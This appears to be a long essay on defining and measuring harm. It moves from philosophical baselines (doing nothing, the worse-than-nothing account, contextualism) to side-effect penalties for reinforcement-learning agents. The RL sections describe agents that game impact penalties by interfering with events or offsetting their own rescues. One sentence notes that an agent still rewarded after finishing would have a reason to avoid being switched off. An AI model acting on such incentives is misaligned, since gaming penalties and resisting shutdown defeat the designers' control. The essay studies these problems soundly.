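Suppose a doctor switches from one option to another whenever the switch would help at least as many patients as it would harm. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for two-thirds of patients, so the doctor switches to them. Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for two-thirds, so the doctor switches again. But no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for two-thirds, so the doctor switches back to no treatment. The trial results alone guarantee this cycle, however individual patients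 would respond, because they imply that at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics.

Interventionist harm can't produce such a circle. It gives each treatment a single expected utility, and numbers can always be put in order.

The circle is a serious problem for a rule that only counts patients, but Richens and colleagues' measure also includes how much each patient gains or loses. Moving from no treatment to strong antibiotics lowers a third of patients by two ranks each and raises the other two-thirds by one rank each, so gross harm and gross benefit are both 2/3 of a rank per patient. Moving from strong to weak antibiotics gives the same two figures. Moving from no treatment to weak antibiotics lowers two-thirds of patients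 by one rank each and raises the other third by two ranks each, so harm and benefit are again both 2/3. Since all three comparisons are ties, the doctor has no reason to keep switching from one option to the next.

By the theorem, gross benefit minus gross harm always equals the difference in expected utility, so a doctor who switches whenever gross benefit exceeds gross harm will rank treatments exactly as one who uses interventionist harm. Sawant and Stensrud trace the circle to ignoring the size of gains and losses, and they note that it can't arise when there are only two outcomes, such as death and survival. They cite Richens and colleagues as a source of the definition they attack, but the definition that fails is a different one, the harm rate, which *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) calls the "fraction negatively affected".

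The circle also requires a new baseline at each step. If we compare every option with no treatment, the harm rate is 0 for no treatment, 1/3 for strong antibiotics and 2/3 for weak antibiotics, which ranks them without a circle. A moving baseline can cause a different problem for gross harm. Suppose a hospital accepts any change whose gross harm compared with current practice is at most 0.1. Ten changes in a row could each take 0.1 from the same patients, leaving them worse off by 1 in total. Scauda and colleagues therefore measure harm from the policy in use at the start and consider moving each group directly to its best treatment. The direct move never has more gross harm than the separate steps combined.

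Interventionist harm has its own weakness, because the result depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud try two other scales that keep the six outcomes in the same order. With values of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics average 6, weak antibiotics 5 and no treatment about 4.2. Values of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverse the ranking, and no treatment comes first with about 6.7. They add that a suitable scale could produce any ranking of the three. Gross harm depends on the scale in the same way. Only the harm rate can be calculated without a scale, and leaving out the scale leads to the circle.

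So the harm rate fails as a rule for choosing between pairs of options, but gross harm may still be useful. Scauda and colleagues describe an example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. The treatment kills no women who would have lived without it, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21% who would have lived. The harm delta is the same for both sexes, and Scauda and colleagues find it very difficult to say whether the harm to men is a reason not to treat them. But if there isn't enough of the treatment for everyone, they think it is uncontroversial that women should get it first. Gross harm therefore has a modest use in deciding between groups with equal harm deltas.

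### Adding up harm to different people

In these medical examples, every patient in a group faces the same prospects. Someone who takes treatment 2 accepts a 10% chance of being killed when they would have lived, in return for a 40% chance of being saved. Letting benefits cancel harms is harder to justify when one person benefits and another is harmed. Beckers and colleagues use a well-known case in which five hospital patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man called Billy walks past. If the doctors kill Billy for his organs, the harm delta is −4 lives compared with leaving him alone. The gross harm is one life, and Billy gets nothing in return.

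Beckers and colleagues think their measure gives the right answer here even if we simply add up the harm to each person. If the default is that Billy and the patients continue in their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. This works only if the patients' default is a state that leads to death. If the default were survival for everyone, leaving Billy alone would harm five people, since his organs would have saved them, and killing him would harm only one.

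They reject simple addition as a general method. They are concerned about whether one person's unit of harm equals another's, which groups bear the harm, and how risk is spread. To illustrate the last concern, suppose a policy gives n people probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of suffering one unit of harm. The expected total is p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. This total is 1 whether the policy is certain to harm one particular person or gives everyone a 1/n chance of being harmed, but most people find the first much worse.

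Following earlier work by Heidari and colleagues, they first propose replacing each probability p with a weight w(p) before adding. In one example, a manufacturer must choose a speed for its driverless cars. The probability of a fatal crash is one in a million per trip at the speed limit and one in two million at 80% of the limit. A safe trip has a utility of 1 at the speed limit and 0.9 at the lower speed, a fatal crash has a utility of −1,000,000, and the default utility is 1.

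At the speed limit, one trip in two million ends in a crash that driving more slowly would have prevented, so the expected harm is about 0.5. At the lower speed, almost every trip loses 0.1, so the expected harm is about 0.1. The lower speed therefore has less expected harm, but most people drive at the limit and want a car that does the same. Beckers and colleagues explain this by supposing that people treat the probability of a crash as zero. If the weight w(1/2,000,000) is 0 and the weight of near-certainty is 1, the expected harm is 0 at the limit and still 0.1 at the lower speed.

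Beckers and colleagues apply the same idea to a puzzle from Norcross. One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches. Five million headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, because people drive to the pharmacy for headache pills. Yet exposing five million people to the same risk from poisonous gas seems worse than one death. They reply that these judgments do not form a circle, because people ignore the familiar risk of driving and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas.

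This is a plausible account of how people think, but a poor way to measure harm. In both of Norcross's cases, the expected number of deaths is five. Over ten billion trips, driving at the limit would kill about 5,000 more people than driving at the lower speed, yet the weighted total would still be zero. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people may reasonably accept more risk from activities they consider part of a normal life, and they leave policymakers to balance how people judge risks against how they should. But a preference for getting somewhere quickly should be counted in the value of the trip, because changing the probabilities to reflect it hides the deaths.

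Weighting doesn't reliably solve the problem of the single victim either. Certain harm to one person counts as worse than a 1/n risk of the same harm to each of n people only if w(1/n) is less than 1/n. Heidari and colleagues' weights exaggerate small probabilities, which makes the spread risk look worse.

The other proposal, the penalty for harming one group disproportionately, does better here. The policy that does one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000 causes an average harm of 0.01 per person. If all the victims belong to a minority of 5,000, that group's average harm is 0.2. If a penalty of 500 applies whenever a listed group's average exceeds the general average by more than 0.1, the policy's total is then 1,500. If the victims are instead chosen at random, the minority's average is about 0.01, so no penalty applies and the total is 1,000.

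Beckers and colleagues allow a group to consist of one person. Someone certain to be harmed then has an average of 1, which triggers the penalty, while a 1/n risk for everyone puts nobody above the average. This approach leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it also protects Billy if the penalty is large enough.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the groups, the margin and the penalty, and these choices can affect the ranking more than the amount of harm does. With a penalty of 500, a policy that did one unit of harm to each of 1,499 people, spread evenly across the groups, would rank above the one that harmed 1,000 members of the minority. The penalty is also the same whether a group barely exceeds the margin or suffers nearly all the harm. And if every available policy harms some listed group disproportionately, every total includes the same 500, so the ranking is the same as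 under simple addition.

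## Doing nothing as the baseline for a single action

The harm delta and gross harm both need a baseline, and doing nothing is the one most people choose first. It is nearly always an option, and someone who leaves you alone doesn't seem to be harming you. But "doing nothing" can mean several things, and the same act may be a harm compared with one and a benefit compared with another.

### What counts as doing nothing

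Suppose a driver is approaching a bend. If doing nothing means not moving, her hands stay still and the car runs off the road. If it means continuing what she was doing, she steers round the bend as usual. If it means leaving a default policy in force, the result depends on whether she has switched on the system that keeps the car in its lane. If it means she isn't there, there is no car on the bend. Suppose she brakes so hard that her passenger bruises his shoulder. She has harmed him compared with steering normally, but helped him compared with not moving.

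Eggleston defends two of these readings, inactivity and absence. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, describes a case in which they lead to opposite verdicts. An agent stands at a panel of 100 buttons, numbered 0 to 99. Suppose each button gives a victim as much pain as its number, and the pain is 100 if nobody presses anything. The agent presses 99. If he had stayed at the panel and pressed nothing, the victim would have suffered 100, so the harm delta is −1. But a second person nearby left on seeing the agent at the panel, and would otherwise have pressed 0. If the agent had been absent, the victim would therefore have felt no pain, so the harm delta is +99.

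Norcross rejects both readings. He argues that once we know what every button does, we know that pressing 99 was a terrible choice, and calling it a benefit doesn't make it any better. He concludes that harm has no place in fundamental moral thinking. That may be true for someone comparing all the options before choosing, since the baseline doesn't affect how the options rank. But a court deciding whether to award compensation needs a baseline to determine whether someone was harmed.

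### The worse-than-nothing account

Daniel Immerman proposes a narrower kind of inactivity as the baseline. On his worse-than-nothing account, an act harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing *to them* during the same period. In that baseline, the agent may still do other things. Suppose Ann hits Ben on the shoulder. If she hadn't, she would have pulled his hair, but if she had done nothing to him, she would have pestered the person in the next seat. An account based on what would have happened without the blow compares it with the hair-pulling, whereas Immerman compares it with Ben being left alone.

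In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman argues for this baseline from three requirements. A baseline should hold outside factors constant, so that we don't blame a treatment for the disease it slows. It should be neutral, because an act can be better than a terrible alternative and still be very bad. It should also allow that someone can be obliged to do harm. If a parent can stop a dog from attacking their toddler only by throwing a rock at it, the parent ought to throw the rock, but doing so still harms the dog.

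The account correctly counts it as a harm when the coach chokes a philosopher he would otherwise have dismembered, because the philosopher would have been better off if the coach had done nothing to him. It also avoids counting some benefits as harms. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman gives the example of a man who cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words. If he hadn't, he would have taken her out for a meal, which she would have enjoyed even more. The closest-world account wrongly implies that the kind words harmed her.

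Cases are harder when somebody else would have done the damage. Pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a drunk driver is a benefit on Immerman's account even if it breaks both her legs, which seems right. But suppose two rival gangs each send a man to kill the same politician, and the first man shoots him knowing that the second otherwise would. The politician would have died anyway, so on this account the shooting did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues have a similar case in which a military drone must decide whether to bomb a camp that holds either refugees or rebels who are about to kill the refugees. The drone bombs the camp, which turns out to hold the refugees, and kills them. They were going to die unless the drone hit the rebels, so compared with doing nothing, the bombing could only have helped them. Beckers and colleagues nevertheless think it harmed them.

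Immerman replies that the shooting isn't a harm on the closest-world account either. He adds that we don't say a rescuer harmed someone if he pushes her out of the way of one car and another car kills her. He also suggests assessing several people's actions together. If one gangster poisons a witness and his partner then stabs the witness to death, together they have left the witness worse off than if neither had acted. This is a good answer for the gangsters' case, but it doesn't obviously work for the politician's, because the second gunman never does anything.

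The account agrees with most people's intuitions about omissions. When Batman keeps the golf clubs he had meant for Robin, Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing to him, so Batman has only failed to benefit him. The same is true if Batman gives the clubs to the Joker, even though that is an act. Immerman thinks our intuitions conflict when Batman gives Robin the clubs and then takes them back. His account can explain the conflict, because the two acts together leave Robin where he started, but the second act alone leaves him worse off.

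### When doing nothing is the wrong thing to do

If doing nothing is the baseline, it always has a harm delta of zero. Someone who adopts a dog and never feeds it therefore doesn't harm the dog, and someone who lets his niece drown when he is supposed to be watching her at the beach doesn't harm her. Immerman accepts this, saying that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm. He says that ignoring a drowning child is far worse than accidentally stepping on a stranger's foot, though only the second is a harm. Distinguishing harm from neglect also preserves the intuition that, other things being equal, harming someone is worse than failing to help them, so that drowning the niece would have been even worse than letting her drown.

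The position is consistent, but a rule against harm would then permit the neglect, and some other rule would have to forbid it. Some of these cases do count as harm if the period considered is extended to include earlier actions. If another family would have taken the dog, adopting and then neglecting it left it worse off than if the owner had never been involved. If the uncle hadn't offered to watch his niece, her parents would have watched her. People who neglect someone in their care have often done something earlier that kept others from helping. The passer-by who ignores a drowning child hasn't kept anyone else from helping, so his omission still has a harm delta of zero.

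It is also unclear what doing nothing to someone involves. Immerman notes that even breathing in the same room as another person uses up a little of their oxygen. He considers taking "nothing" to mean either virtually nothing or neither harming nor benefiting the person, but doesn't choose between them. The first option requires a threshold for how much effect is too much. The second would make the account circular, since it would define harm by reference to harm.

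Johansson and Risberg (2025) raise a more damaging objection in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*. In their example, a man kicks someone very hard while singing him a nice song, and would have kicked him even without the song. Suppose the kick is worth −10 to the victim and the song +4, for a total of −6. If the man had done nothing to him, the total would have been 0, so the account implies that *singing* harmed the victim. If the kick is instead worth −4 and the song +10, the total is +6, and the account implies that the kick did no harm.

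Both verdicts are absurd, and the account is hard to repair without creating new problems. One revision compares the singing with a world in which the man neither sings nor does anything instead. But he may be kicking and singing to show that he can do two things at once. He then wouldn't have kicked without singing, so the singing still counts as a harm. Another revision counts the singing as a harm if the victim would have been worse off had the man *only* sung than had he done nothing. This correctly implies that the singing is harmless, but it fails when someone injects a person with two chemicals that cause great pleasure together and great pain separately. Each injection would count as a harm, although the person receives both and feels great pleasure.

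A harm delta works for the kick and the song if each option is a complete course of action. Kicking and singing has a delta of 6 compared with doing nothing, and −4 compared with kicking alone, which is the benefit of the song. So assessing one part of what someone does requires holding the rest fixed, which means the baseline is no longer doing nothing.

Johansson and Risberg had already criticised Immerman's account in *Against the Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm* (2023). In one of their cases, Batman asks Catwoman, a golf expert, which clubs to buy for Robin, and she recommends an excellent set. Otherwise she would have recommended a cheaper one. But if she had ignored the question, Batman would unknowingly have bought an even better set. Immerman's account implies that her advice harmed Robin. Johansson and Risberg now admit that this is defensible, because Batman was already on his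 way to buying the better clubs when she intervened. Their concession relies on another meaning of doing nothing, in which events already under way continue.

### A careless surgeon

A patient's health is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 and will fall to 60 without surgery. A surgeon begins to operate. Halfway through, stopping would leave the patient at 0, and finishing with ordinary care would leave them at 90. She finishes carelessly and leaves them at 40.

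| Baseline | Patient's health | Harm delta of careless completion |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping midway | 0 | −40 |
| Surgery never begun | 60 | +20 |
| The patient's condition before surgery | 70 | +30 |
| Standard care | 90 | +50 |

The surgeon did 40 points of good compared with stopping. She did 20 points of harm compared with not operating, 30 compared with the patient's condition before surgery, and 50 compared with operating carefully. The before-and-after comparison overstates the harm she did because the patient would have lost 10 of those 30 points to the disease anyway. The 50 points combine the 20 that the patient lost compared with no surgery and the 30 that a careful operation would have added.

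Each meaning of doing nothing leads to a different row. If the surgeon stops moving, the patient ends up at 0. If she continues operating as she should have, the patient ends up at 90. If she is absent, the patient could end up at 60, or at 90 if a colleague would have taken over. Immerman's rule about the same period also gives two answers. If the act is the careless second half of the operation, doing nothing means stopping, and she benefited the patient. If the act is the whole operation, doing nothing means never starting, and she harmed them.

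A harm delta of −40 would be useless for judging the surgeon afterwards, because once she has opened the patient up, almost anything she does short of killing them counts as a benefit compared with doing nothing. But it is the figure she needs if her hands start to shake halfway through and she has to decide whether to go on.

### Other baselines

Richens and colleagues don't think doing nothing is always the right comparison. They suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical policy. Patients on a placebo still get a pill and some attention, which helps separate the effect of the drug from the effect of being treated. Comparing the drug with no treatment can be misleading if, for example, the untreated patients in a trial receive extra care to compensate. The trial would then underestimate the drug's own effect.

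If standard care is the baseline, an omission can count as harm. If a doctor withholds a standard treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80%, the harm delta is 0.3 lives. For a bystander with no duty to treat anyone, Richens and colleagues would use no treatment as the baseline, so the delta is zero even though both people did the same thing. The disadvantage is that standard practice may itself be bad. If the usual operation leaves patients at 50 when they would have been at 60 without it, the delta for performing it is zero against standard care and +10 against not operating.

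A default policy raises a similar problem when it works well on average but fails in a particular case. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses an AI system to look for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family points out that a human would probably have found it. The hospital answers that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes that the policy could have produced. If the system misses 4 tumours in 100 and doctors miss 7, the hospital is right that adopting it did good. But the family is asking about one patient, and we can't measure the harm from the system's mistakes against a baseline that includes them.

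Immerman also considers using the moral minimum as the baseline, where the agent meets every obligation and does nothing more. This makes neglecting a dog a harm, because a responsible owner would have fed it. But it implies that the parent who throws the rock doesn't harm the attacking dog, because throwing the rock was obligatory. Conversely, if someone promises a relative $100 and gives them $70, the harm delta is $30 compared with keeping the promise, even though the relative is $70 better off than if the person had done nothing. Breaking the promise may be wrong, but it seems odd to call the $70 harmful.

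Norcross first proposed in *Harming In Context* (2005) that the baseline depends on the conversation. On his view, to say that an act harmed someone is to say that they would have been better off under "the appropriate alternative", and the context, including the speakers' moral concerns, determines which alternative that is. With the 100 buttons, it is hard to imagine a conversation where the appropriate alternative isn't pressing 0, so pressing 99 was a harm.

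Eggleston objects that a speaker could then truthfully call an act a harming one day and truthfully deny it the next. Norcross replies that many ordinary words work this way. A politician's claim that her proposal is popular may be true when she is speaking to a cheering crowd and false when she is speaking to a hostile one. What counts as polite also depends on whose manners are being discussed. He adds that such shifts are rare with harm, since people discussing a poke in the eye will almost always compare it with not being poked.

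This is a reasonable answer about language, but Immerman's objection is more serious. When philosophers discuss the coach, they say explicitly that he would otherwise have dismembered his victim, and they still think the choking was a harm. Norcross must either accept dismemberment as the appropriate alternative, which gives the wrong verdict, or explain why it isn't appropriate. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, also thinks Norcross has trouble specifying the context and the alternative, and would rather make the contrast explicit. But Immerman points out that almost any act is then a harm compared with some alternative. For example, giving a needy person $100 is a harm compared with giving them $200.

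### Taking the worst result

One way to avoid choosing a baseline is to compare the act with every available alternative and keep the largest harm delta. This gives

max over b of E[value if b] − E[value if a]

which is the regret of the act. For the careless surgeon it is 50. But regret counts every choice except the best as a harm, including the gift of $100.

Richens and colleagues reject taking the largest harm over all baselines, because it gives undesirable results in every example they examine. Their own measure compares outcomes patient by patient, which makes the problem worse. Neither of the two treatments that each save 80% of patients has any regret compared with the other, yet both count as harmful under the largest-harm rule, because some of those who die on one would have survived on the other. Richens and colleagues allow that the rule may be a fair standard for a doctor who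 can tell in advance which treatment will work for whom, but few doctors can.

The opposite approach is to call an act harmful only if it has a positive delta against every baseline. By that test, the careless surgeon would not have done harm, because the patient is better off than if the surgeon had stopped. If we leave out stopping, the surgeon did harm relative to each of the other three baselines, though the amount differs.

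### Reasons for choosing a baseline

The surgeon herself created the situation in which stopping would be fatal, which is a good reason to leave out stopping, but this can't be a general rule. Immerman describes someone who poisons a drink, changes his mind and knocks the glass out of the victim's hand, causing a minor injury. Immerman counts knocking the glass away as a benefit, and anyone deciding whether to do it should agree. The earlier poisoning matters if we are asking what the poisoner did to the victim overall, but it doesn't make knocking the glass away any less sensible.

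The purpose of the comparison can therefore justify the baseline without any view about anyone's duties. A surgeon deciding whether to continue an operation should compare continuing with stopping. A patient deciding whether to have the operation should compare having it with not having it, and a researcher testing a drug should compare it with a placebo.

Compensation, by contrast, raises a moral and legal question, since whether the surgeon owes the patient for 20 points or 50 depends on whether the patient was entitled to a competent operation. The default utility that Beckers and colleagues use also brings in a moral question, as they recognise when they discuss a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain. People who disagree about whether this is a harm can be described as disagreeing about the right default, which makes the disagreement clearer, though the definition can't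 resolve it.

Immerman prefers a baseline without moral content mainly because people can do harm while meeting their obligations, as the parent with the rock does, and can break an obligation without doing harm. With such a baseline, moral duties could also still be explained in terms of harm. If one of our duties is to do no harm, and harm means leaving someone worse off than if we had done our duty, the explanation is circular, though Immerman doesn't think this is necessarily fatal. His own baseline avoids the circle as long as "nothing" doesn't mean "neither harm nor benefit". But we still have to decide when the act begins, and depending on that choice, the surgeon's act counts as a benefit of 40 or a harm of 20.

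A baseline with moral content can still be useful when its duties are defined independently of harm. If a contract or clinical guideline sets out the surgeon's duties, the harm delta can measure how much the patient lost because the surgeon didn't fulfill them.

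## Doing nothing as the baseline for a sequence of actions

When an agent acts many times, "if it had done nothing" can mean that it never acted or that it skipped only its latest action. Suppose someone lights a campfire and walks away, and the fire spreads and burns down a forest. They did harm compared with never lighting the fire, but walking away did no harm compared with standing next to it and doing nothing, because the fire would have spread either way.

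Researchers have worked on this problem in reinforcement learning, where a machine, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Designers usually write a reward that covers only the task. A robot that earns more for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase in its path, because nothing in the reward mentions vases. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also stop the robot from ever making an omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty instead:

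total reward = task reward − β × d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, bₜ is a baseline state, d measures how far sₜ falls short of or differs from bₜ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the reward for saving a few seconds, but the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

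The penalty has to use the deviation d as a proxy for lost value, so it isn't a harm delta. A designer who could write down the value of every state could have put it in the reward to begin with. Marklund and colleagues add that researchers on side effects use the baseline to measure and limit what an agent changes, not to judge whether the agent performs better than no agent.

### Three baseline states

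Suppose the agent always has a null action, which has the same effect as switching it off for one step. Let N(s, k) be the state that results if the agent starts in state s and does nothing for k steps.

| Baseline | bₜ | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | The world when the agent began |
| Inaction | N(s₀, t) | The world now, if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | N(sₜ₋₁, 1) | The world now, if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action |

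The starting-state and inaction baselines are the same if nothing changes without the agent. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and linked each of the three baselines to an assumption about how the world comes to be as people want it. The starting-state baseline makes sense if people have already arranged things as they want them, the inaction baseline if events already under way will lead to what people want, and the stepwise baseline if people keep rearranging things in response to the agent.

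### Interference

Krakovna and colleagues test the starting-state baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who will eat it when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent penalized for departing from that state has a reason to knock the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

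The inaction baseline solves the problem because the customer also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing. The baseline is meant to filter out changes, good or bad, that the agent didn't cause. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give a formal test for whether a penalty creates an incentive to interfere. They set the task reward to zero, so that the agent's only reason to act is to avoid the penalty. The penalty fails the test if any course of action then earns more than the baseline course. They prove that their method, which uses the inaction baseline, passes in any world without chance events.

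### Offsetting

In another simulation, a vase is on the conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase differs from the baseline on every later step. Suppose the agent loses 1 for each such step. If it rescues the vase with 18 steps left and keeps it off the belt, it earns 50 − 18 = 32. If it puts the vase back and the difference ends after 3 steps, it earns 50 − 3 = 47. The agent therefore collects its reward and then lets the vase break, which is called offsetting.

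Offsetting arises because the penalty treats a rescued vase as a disturbance. A true harm delta wouldn't have this problem, because saving the vase has a negative delta compared with inaction, and putting it back would undo that benefit.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive in a different way. It penalizes the agent when it takes the vase off the belt, which is also when the agent receives the reward. On the next step, the baseline is a world in which the vase is already safe, so leaving it alone brings no penalty.

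### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The simplest form of the stepwise baseline misses delayed damage. Suppose an agent on a roof drops a vase, which falls for three steps before it breaks. One step after the agent lets go, the vase is still intact, as it would have been if the agent had held on. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing instead of the latest action wouldn't have saved it. The world is therefore no worse than the baseline at any step.

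The solution is to compare futures instead of present states. An inaction rollout is a prediction of what will happen if the agent does nothing from some state onward. One rollout starts from the state after the agent's action, and another from the state after the null action. If the value of every state were known, this would amount to comparing two quantities:

- **V0(s)** is the expected value of doing nothing from state s onward.
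- **Q0(s, a)** is the expected value of taking action a in state s and doing nothing afterwards.

The stepwise harm delta of the action is V0(s) − Q0(s, a). For letting go of the vase, it is 10 − 0 = 10, and the agent incurs it immediately.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, add up the whole of each rollout and give later steps less weight:

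rollout value of s = (1 − γ) × [V(s) + γV(N(s, 1)) + γ²V(N(s, 2)) + …]

Here V is whatever stands in for value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Rollouts can also exaggerate harm, because they assume that the agent will never act again. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent deciding whether to jump couldn't include its landing in the calculation. Similarly, the surgeon's patient would have a health of 60 without surgery, 0 if the surgeon stopped halfway and 90 after a careful operation. Beginning the operation has a stepwise harm delta of 60 − 0 = +60, and finishing it carefully has one of 0 − 90 = −90. A rule against any step with a positive delta would forbid the operation, even though it leaves the patient 30 points better off. Lindner and colleagues suggest rolling out what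 the agent plans to do next. The calculation would then include the landing, but the result would depend on whether the plan is good and whether the agent follows it.

### The open door

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives an agent no incentive to prevent delayed harm from its own earlier actions. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, so the agent incurs the penalty then, whether or not it later closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent incurs no further penalty for leaving the door open.

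If the vase is worth 10, opening the door has a stepwise harm delta of +10, closing it has one of −10, and walking away has one of 0. What the agent does next depends on how the penalty treats these numbers:

| What the penalty counts | Total if the agent leaves the door open | Total if it closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Losses only | 10 | 10 |
| Any change, good or bad | 10 | 20 |
| The signed harm delta | 10 | 0 |

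Only the signed harm delta counts closing the door as an improvement. A penalty on any change even makes closing it score worse than leaving it open. The problem therefore comes from combining the stepwise comparison with a penalty that never treats repairs as improvements, not from the stepwise comparison alone.

But giving the agent credit for improvements would bring back interference, because the penalty uses a stand-in for value, and signed differences are safe only if the values are about right. If the stand-in is the number of things the agent could still do, taking the sushi off the belt counts as an improvement, since an uneaten dish leaves more options open. The agent would therefore take the sushi to earn the credit.

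In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) describes a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. In her second example, a car drives towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving unless the agent brakes, so running over the pedestrian is the default. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to stop, and a penalty on any change would probably discourage it from stopping. The inaction baseline, in which the car never left, gives the agent a reason to stop.

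Braking and closing the door are both offsetting, since the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. They are desirable because the moving car and the open door were only means to an end. Putting the vase back on the belt is undesirable because saving it was the point of the task. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive that the inaction baseline creates for all three actions.

Krakovna proposes using the inaction baseline and designing the task reward so that the agent has a reason to preserve the result of the task. The designer could give a reward of 3 for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of 50 once for the rescue. With a penalty of 1 per step, the agent then earns 2 per step by leaving the vase alone, so it no longer gains by putting the vase back on the belt. If such a reward isn't feasible, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state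 whenever the agent earns a reward, which would make the rescued vase part of the new baseline. Restarting the baseline works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements, and it still requires rollouts to detect delayed effects.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding an agent for every step on which its task remains done. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task done. Second, many tasks have no end point, and the agent receives rewards bit by bit instead. Third, an agent that keeps receiving rewards after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem. The first objection seems less serious than the others, since a designer has to balance the task reward against the penalty anyway.

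### When the null action causes a crash

Doing nothing is usually safe for a robot that cleans floors, but it soon leads to a crash for a car on a winding road. Krakovna and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that an agent driving such a car would incur no stepwise penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. Measuring against doing nothing from the start doesn't always avoid this problem. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving, so even that baseline ends in a crash.

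Following the road would be a better default, but a default like this has to be designed for each task. Doing nothing was appealing because it required no knowledge of the task. Lindner and colleagues consider finding safe baselines for tasks that need constant control an open problem. Marklund and colleagues mention a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy that avoids the null action. In her setting, an agent can hand any decision to a human, and the baseline is an agent that always does so. In the car, this would mean handing control back to the human, which is sensible if the human is awake and ready to drive.

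### Chance

If the world involves chance, the baseline includes every state that doing nothing could lead to. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. Suppose an agent stops the person whenever they would have knocked it over, but breaks the vase itself in one-ninth of the remaining cases. The vase still breaks 10% of the time, so the harm delta is zero. But the agent has interfered with the person in a tenth of all cases and broken a vase that would have survived in another tenth. Krakovna and colleagues would therefore compare the agent's effects with what would have happened in the same case, with every chance event held fixed. They don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

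Lindner and colleagues favour the opposite approach, following an earlier suggestion by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. In a chaotic world, even moving around a room may change the weather later, so every action leads to a history that differs greatly from the baseline. An agent penalised heavily for such differences would never do anything. Comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of particular histories removes most of these differences, since moving around a room doesn't make hurricanes more likely.

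The choice is again between gross harm and the harm delta. Comparing case by case detects the broken vase but requires knowledge nobody has outside a simulation. Comparing averages requires only probabilities, but then the vase the agent saved offsets the one it broke.

### What stands in for value

The crudest measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Its flaw is that the penalty reaches its maximum after one irreversible action, so an agent that breaks a hundred vases is penalized no more than an agent that breaks one.

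Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability looks at every state the world could be in, not only at the baseline. Let R(s; y) be the reachability of state y from state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, γⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps, and 0 if there is no route. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

d(sₜ, bₜ) = average over all states y of max(0, R(bₜ; y) − R(sₜ; y))

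Breaking a second vase now carries a larger penalty, because it rules out all the states in which that vase is whole. Like gross harm, the formula counts losses and ignores gains, but it averages over the states the agent could reach rather than over the people the agent might affect.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, which may be random, and the agent learns how well it could do on each. For an action a in state s,

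penalty = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, null)|

where Qᵢ is the most reward of type i that the agent could expect after that action. Turner and colleagues then divide the penalty by a scaling term and multiply it by a chosen weight before subtracting it from the task reward. The idea is that most goals depend on the same things. Breaking expensive equipment makes it harder to do many jobs, probably including the one the designer really wanted, so protecting many arbitrary goals tends to protect the right one too.

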